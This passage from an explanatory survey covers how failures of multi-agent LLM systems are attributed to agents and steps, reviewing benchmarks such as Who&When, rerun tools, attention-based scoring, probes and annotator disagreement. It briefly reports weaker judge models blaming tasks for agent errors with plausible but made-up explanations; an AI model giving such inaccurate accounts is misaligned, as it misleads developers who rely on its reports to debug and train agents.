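Tool faults can look like bad planning. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied failures of Magentic-One, a team of agents in which an orchestrator gives instructions to specialists such as a web browser. The browsing agent kept scrolling down one screen at a time because it had no tool for jumping to the bottom of a page, and it couldn't process PDFs. Better instructions from the orchestrator did not help. After the researchers added a tool for jumping to the bottom and revised the PDF handling, better instructions were enough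 to solve three of the failed tasks.

A faulty grader can fail an agent that has done nothing wrong. SWE-bench Verified gives coding agents real bug reports and runs tests on their repairs. In February 2026, OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its value, partly because many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions (Epoch AI, *SWE-bench Verified*, 2026). OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the problems in training, which can let an agent pass on problems it could not otherwise solve.

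As an agent improves, a faulty grader causes a larger share of its recorded failures. Suppose the tests reject one correct solution in ten. An agent that solves 50 of 100 tasks has 50 real failures and 5 false ones. An agent that solves 90 has 10 real failures and 9 false ones, so grader errors account for nearly half of its recorded failures.

People can usually tell an agent's errors from defects in the task. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Hu, Shukla and Huang had annotators sort coding agents' failures into these two categories, with task defects including vague specifications, flaky tests and broken environments. The annotators' agreement had a kappa of 0.929, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. An automated judge that could run the code reached a kappa of 0.833 against the human labels. Weaker judge models tended to attribute agent errors to the task,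 with plausible but made-up explanations. Developers who train agents on their failures need to distinguish the two kinds of failure, because treating a task defect as an agent error teaches the agent to correct a mistake it didn't make.

### Score goals, actions and effects separately

If the fault is in the model, the tester still needs to know which part of the decision it got wrong. Some benchmarks for embodied agents, which act through a real or simulated body, test the parts separately. *Embodied Agent Interface* (2024) does this for household tasks in two simulators, using a formal notation for goals, states and actions so that a program can score each answer. For an instruction to put a clean cup on the table, the parts might look like this:

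| Ability | What the model receives | What it should produce | A possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal interpretation | The instruction and the objects in the room | The cup is clean and on the table | Adding "the tap is on" to the goal |
| Action sequencing | The correct goal and the starting state | Pick up the cup, wash it, carry it, put it down | Washing the cup before picking it up |
| Prediction of effects | One action, such as washing | What must be true before it and what is true after it | Leaving out that the tap must be on |

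The benchmark also scores a fourth ability, breaking a goal into subgoals.

A misread instruction can't lower the action-sequencing score, because the model receives the correct goal for that test. The separate scores are less useful for predicting performance on a whole run. A model that gets each of the three parts right 90% of the time would complete about 73% of tasks if errors were independent and any error caused the task to fail. But a robot might recover from an error by seeing that the cup is still dirty and washing it again, and errors might be linked if one wrong belief about taps causes mistakes in both its plan and its predictions.

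Another approach is to start from complete failed runs and label the module at fault. AgentErrorBench does this for 200 failures from a household simulation, general research questions and a simulated online shop, according to *CatchBench* (2026). Complete runs include errors that arise only when modules interact, but experts have to judge which module was responsible.

### One error, two agents to blame

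When a run has dozens of steps, the tester also needs to know which step to correct. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines the decisive error as the earliest mistaken step whose correction would turn the failure into a success, and the responsible agent as the one that took that step.

Suppose a team of agents has to work out how much a town's population grew between 2010 and 2020:

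| Step | Agent | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner | Asked the researcher for both figures and told the verifier to check them against the source |
| 2 | Researcher | Reported 41,200 for 2020 and 38,500 for 2010, but took the second figure from the row for 2011 |
| 3 | Calculator | Subtracted the figures and got 2,700 |
| 4 | Verifier | Checked the subtraction, did not open the source, and approved the result |
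| 5 | Planner | Gave 2,700 as the answer |

The population in 2010 was 37,900, so the correct answer is 3,300. If the researcher had read the right row, the team would have succeeded. The decisive error is therefore step 2, and the researcher is responsible, under Zhang and colleagues' definition.

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a different convention. If a later agent has the explicit job of catching a mistake, the run counts as recoverable until that agent fails to catch it. By this convention, the decisive error is step 4 and the verifier is responsible.

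The label therefore depends on the verifier's instructions, and an annotator who can't see them can't apply Chen and colleagues' rule. If the planner had asked the verifier to check only the arithmetic, the rule would assign the failure to the researcher again.

Small differences in wording can also change which step is blamed. Chen and colleagues' formal definition attributes the failure to the earliest step after which every feasible continuation fails. Taken literally, that would usually be the final answer, because the planner could still have opened the source at step 5. Their rule about assigned jobs prevents that result. *HPFA* (Zhu, Lai and colleagues, 2026) attributes the failure to the earliest step for which at least one replacement leads to success. That could be step 1, where the planner might have warned the researcher about the neighbouring row, although its instruction was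 not wrong.

A team repairing the system doesn't need to choose between the researcher and the verifier. Correcting either step would have prevented this failure, as with the paired delays in the driving example, but a team that repaired only the researcher would still have a verifier that approves wrong figures. The BLAME benchmark in *POIROT* (2026) accounts for failures with more than one faulty agent by requiring a list of all of them. It covers a clinical rehabilitation system and a trading system, both with deliberately introduced faults. Its scoring gives no credit for an incomplete list, such as one that names the researcher but not the verifier.

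### Who&When and the results since

Zhang and colleagues' dataset, Who&When, contains 184 failed runs from 127 systems. Software assembled the teams of agents for 126 of the runs, and the other 58 come from Magentic-One, which people designed. The tasks are mostly questions that require web searches and several steps of reasoning. Annotators reviewed the logs independently, then discussed their disagreements and agreed on one agent and one step responsible for each failure.

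In 2025, the best accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the agent responsible for a failure and 14.2% for identifying the step. The step result was no better than guessing. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) reports the accuracy of random guessing for each part of the dataset, which averages about 24% for agents and 14% for steps.

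Results improved a great deal in 2026. The highest of those below come from Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeFA*. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, simply prompted recent models. Where a paper reports the two parts of Who&When separately, the table combines them:

| Source and method | Model | Runs | Right agent | Right step |
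|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, best prompting | Models of 2025 | 184 | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Zheng and colleagues, prompting | GPT-5.6 Terra | 91 | 65.9% | 47.3% |
| Liao and colleagues, error propagation | GPT-4o | 184 | 69.0% | 44.6% |
| Deng and colleagues, error propagation | GLM-5.2 | 184 | 72.3% | 52.7% |

A newer model with a plain prompt identified the step that caused a failure about as well as an older model with an elaborate method. The test conditions differed, so the results are only roughly comparable, but better models clearly account for part of the progress.

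### Why the agent is easier to name than the step

There are fewer agents than steps because one agent may act many times. If one of a researcher agent's ten steps caused the failure, a judge that picks another of those ten still identifies the right agent.

Many wrong answers are also close to the correct step. When Deng and colleagues gave GLM-5.2 a whole log at once, it identified the exact step in 17.9% of runs but came within one step in 46.7%. Some of these errors may be counting mistakes. Ma and colleagues numbered the steps in the log and added a short reminder of the annotators' guidance, which raised GPT-4o's step accuracy on the Magentic-One runs from 6% to 24%.

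Judges also miss some errors because the consequences look worse than the cause. A plausible wrong click can lead to a page of error messages and failed retries, and a judge may pick one of those as the decisive error. Chen and colleagues found this pattern in new Magentic-One runs, where judges found 8% of the decisive errors that occurred in the first third of a run, 19% of those in the middle third and 52% of those in the last.

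Missing information also makes the step responsible for a failure harder to find. Who&When records each agent's output, but not the full prompt and context the agent received. Chen and colleagues estimate that developers can't reliably attribute at least 21% of its failures from those logs. They built TraceElephant, a benchmark of 220 failures that includes the inputs. With these inputs, their main method found the right agent in 66% of runs and the right step in 30%. With outputs only, it found them in 54% and 17%.

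### Prompt a judge model

The simplest method gives a language model the question and the complete log, and prompts it to name the agent and step responsible for the failure and explain why. This takes a single call, but the model has to find one bad decision among what may be over a hundred steps. One variant shows the model the log step by step and stops when it identifies a decisive error. Another repeatedly halves the log and prompts the model to choose the half that contains the error.

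The best variant depends on the logs and the model. In Deng and colleagues' tests on Who&When, halving the log correctly identified the faulty step most often with all three models, but reading the whole log at once identified the responsible agent more often than halving did with two of the three. A judge should be tested on labelled failures from the system it will be used on.

### Trace how the error spread

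DeFA, the method of Deng and colleagues, reconstructs how information moved through the run:

1. It links each step to the earlier steps whose instructions or results it used.
2. It flags steps that may have broken the task's requirements.
3. It follows each flagged step back to its sources and forward to its effects.
4. A language model compares the candidates and judges which correction would have saved the run.

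In one Who&When run, the agents had to count the films that two top-ten lists had in common. At step 12, the browsing agent retrieved a ranking with *Demon Slayer* in tenth place. At step 16, another agent compared the lists, but left out *Demon Slayer* and counted the film below it in the top ten. Step 19 gave the answer as five instead of six. The retrieved table was correct and step 19 only repeated the mistake, so DeFA attributed the failure to step 16, which matches the annotators' label. A driving module can be judged in the same way, by the input it received.

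Some failures don't spread from one step to another, because the agents keep repeating an action that isn't working. Liao and colleagues therefore search for such loops separately. When they removed this search from their method, step accuracy on the automatically assembled teams fell from 50.0% to 33.3%.

Both methods rely on a model's judgment of what would have happened after a correction, and neither runs the corrected version.

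### Rerun from a corrected step

DoVer, a tool built by Ma and colleagues, tests the correction. It splits a failed run into trials, each starting with a new plan, because an agent that tries four strategies may make a different decisive error in each. For each trial, a language model proposes a faulty step and rewrites the plan or instruction there. Three times, DoVer restores the state saved just before that step, applies the edit and lets the agents continue.

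The researchers count a proposed cause as validated if at least two of the three reruns succeed, and as refuted if the agents follow the edited instruction in at least two reruns and still make little or no progress. In one refuted case, DoVer had attributed the failure to the browsing agent not finding a file and told it to open the file. The agent had already opened it, so following the instruction changed nothing.

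Of 99 trials on one group of Who&When tasks, 16% validated the proposed cause, 5% partly validated it, 21% refuted it and 58% were inconclusive. So many were inconclusive mainly because the agents often failed to carry out the edited instruction, for example when the browser had no way to jump to the bottom of a page.

A cause could also be validated by luck. If a rerun without the edit would succeed 20% of the time, at least two of three reruns would succeed about 10% of the time even if the edit did nothing. A tester should therefore also rerun from the same step without the edit. Ma and colleagues compared DoVer with two methods that give the agent feedback at the end of a run. Neither method rescued any of the 26 failed tasks tested, but that doesn't show how often a rerun without edits or feedback would have succeeded.

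Testing every step like this takes a lot of computation. Zhu and colleagues test fewer steps by finding a successful run of the same task and testing only where the failed run departs from it. This method works only for tasks that the agent sometimes completes.

### Read the model's internal signals

A judge model's internal values can provide evidence missing from its written answer. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) presents SOAP, a method in which an open model reads the log without writing an answer. This model can differ from the one that ran the agents.

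SOAP first collects the internal values for every step in a set of failed runs and finds directions in which ordinary steps tend to score highly. A step that scores low in those directions gets a high error score, *S*. SOAP then uses the model's attention, which determines how strongly it draws on each earlier piece of text, to pass some of a later step's error score back to its likely source:

*S̃ᵢ* = *Sᵢ* + *γBᵢ*

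Here *Bᵢ* is the average error score of the steps after step *i*, weighted by how much each drew on step *i*, and *γ* sets how strongly this counts. For example, suppose the third step of a run drew 90% on the first and 10% on the second, and *γ* is 0.5:

| Step | *S* | *B* | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Wrong click | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| 2. Harmless note | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| 3. Failed retry | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 |

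The failed retry looks worst when each step is judged only by its own score. After the adjustment, SOAP correctly identifies the wrong click as the step at fault. The formula still has a weakness. The harmless note is the second-to-last step, so its average includes only one later step, the retry. The note therefore receives the retry's full score as its *B*, even though the retry hardly drew on it. If the note's base score had been higher, SOAP could have picked the note instead.

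Using a 9-billion-parameter model, SOAP found the right step in 47.6% of the automatically assembled runs and 34.5% of the Magentic-One runs. The best GPT-4o judge in the comparison reached 38.6% and 21.8%, but it did better than SOAP on TraceElephant's Magentic-One runs, with 28.3% against 23.2%. SOAP needs no step labels to build its reference directions, but the researchers used labelled runs to choose its settings.

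### What judges encode but don't report

In a study published in October 2026, Zheng and colleagues examined whether judge models lack the information to find the decisive step or have it but fail to use it. They gave Who&When logs to seven open models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and trained linear probes to identify the decisive step from the models' activations. The probes had higher step accuracy than every prompting method, for every model and on both parts of the dataset. For the largest model, Qwen 2.5 7B, the best prompting method found 14.3% of the decisive steps in the shorter logs, and the probe found 47.6%.

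The researchers then looked for the parts of each model involved in its answer. Attention heads are small units that select which earlier text to draw on. Some heads, called locators, often gave the most weight to the decisive step just before the model answered. Other heads, called writers, most influenced which step number the model gave. The researchers suspected that the two groups were poorly connected, so they took a vote among the locators and added a signal for the winning step to the writers. This raised Qwen 7B's accuracy from 14.3% to 30.2% on the shorter logs, but only from 7.1% to 10.7% on the longer ones.

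The improvement is good evidence that the models encode useful information that their answers leave out, but weaker evidence that they had worked out the cause of the failure. The researchers used labelled examples to train the probes and choose the locators, so both could pick up the annotators' habits, which a model with a plain prompt isn't shown. A probe might also learn where decisive errors usually occur. Chen and colleagues found that these errors cluster early in Magentic-One runs, so a rule that favoured early steps could beat a poor judge without using the log's contents. Comparing the probe with a rule that used only the step's position would test this.

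Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *ReCast* that the internal values for a decisive step look much like those for other steps. This seems to conflict with the probe results, but they measured overall similarity in the model's last layer of neurons, while a probe can use one small difference in any layer. Their method trains a separate network to bring out such differences.

It's unclear whether the largest models have the same gap, because outside researchers can't inspect the internal values of closed models. The closed models that Zheng and colleagues prompted found 43% to 52% of the steps in the shorter logs, while the probes in the small models found 37% to 48%.

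### Are the labels too ambiguous to score against?

All of these accuracy figures assume that the labels are right, but annotators often disagree. How much they disagree depends on what they have to decide:

| Study | What annotators decided | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Agent error or task defect | Kappa of 0.929 |
| Chen and colleagues | The responsible agent | Alpha of 0.72 |
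| Chen and colleagues | The decisive step | Alpha of 0.64 |
| Zhang and colleagues | One agent and one step | About 20% initial disagreement |

Alpha, like kappa, is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for complete agreement. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised it, recommended relying on values of at least 0.8 and drawing only tentative conclusions from values between 0.667 and 0.8. Chen and colleagues' agreement on agents is above 0.667, but their agreement on steps is just below it. They settled on one label for each uncertain case by discussion, which doesn't prove that the other labels were wrong.

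*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim et al., 2026) argues that many failures have no single correct label. Three experts marked every step they considered a cause of failure in 289 runs. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, only 16.2% were marked by all three, and 56.1% were marked by just one. These figures probably overstate the problem for Who&When, where experts must choose one step, because experts who may mark any number of steps have more chances to differ.

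Ma and colleagues found more direct evidence of a problem. They reviewed 29 Who&When failures and considered the labels uncertain in 14. In nine of these, the run contained several trials with separate errors. In five, two agents shared the blame, and in seven the reviewers found no clear error at the labelled step. (Some cases had more than one problem.)

Uncertain labels can reverse a comparison between models, since a good judge can lose points by disagreeing with a bad label. On the 15 clear cases, GPT-5 found the right step 53% of the time and GPT-4o 44%. On the uncertain ones, GPT-5 scored 7% and GPT-4o 24%, which puts GPT-4o slightly ahead over all 29. The groups are very small, and the reviewers had compared the labels with models' answers, which may have influenced which cases they doubted.

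In and colleagues propose ranking the steps by how many experts marked them and scoring how closely a judge's ranking matches. In the population example, suppose all three experts marked the researcher's step, two marked the verifier's and one marked the planner's instruction. A judge that ranked the verifier first, the researcher second and the planner third would score 0.92 out of 1 under the simpler of the paper's two weightings. If only the researcher's step were labeled, the judge's first choice would score zero.

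They go too far in concluding that earlier benchmarks, not weak models, explain the poor results reported for judges. Partial-credit scores are naturally higher, and newer models have also improved greatly on the original single labels. Their ranking of steps is still a better guide to debugging, because a developer can start with the step everyone marked and then look at the others.

The labels are good enough to show large improvements, such as the rise in step accuracy from 14% to over 50%, but not small ones. Liao and colleagues report a lead of 3.45 percentage points over the previous best method on the Magentic-One runs, or two runs out of 58. Zhang and colleagues' annotators were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels, so a lead that small could easily come from errors in the labels.

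Who&When Pro, a 2026 successor, reduces the need for such judgments by injecting known errors. *CatchBench* reports that Who&When Pro has 12,326 runs, including some with images and video. *Fine-MFA* (2026) also covers runs that mix text and images, and tests whether a judge can point to the evidence and trace how an error passed between text and images.

Injected errors appear to be easier to find than natural ones. On the text runs of Who&When Pro, where the errors are injected, GLM-5.2 with the whole log and a plain prompt found 69.7% of the faulty steps, and DeFA found 80.3%. With the same setup, GLM-5.2 found only 17.9% on Who&When, where the failures are natural. Who&When Pro's clearer labels probably explain part of the difference, but an inserted mistake may also stand out from the text around it. A judge that does well on injected errors still needs a test on natural failures from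 the system it will diagnose.
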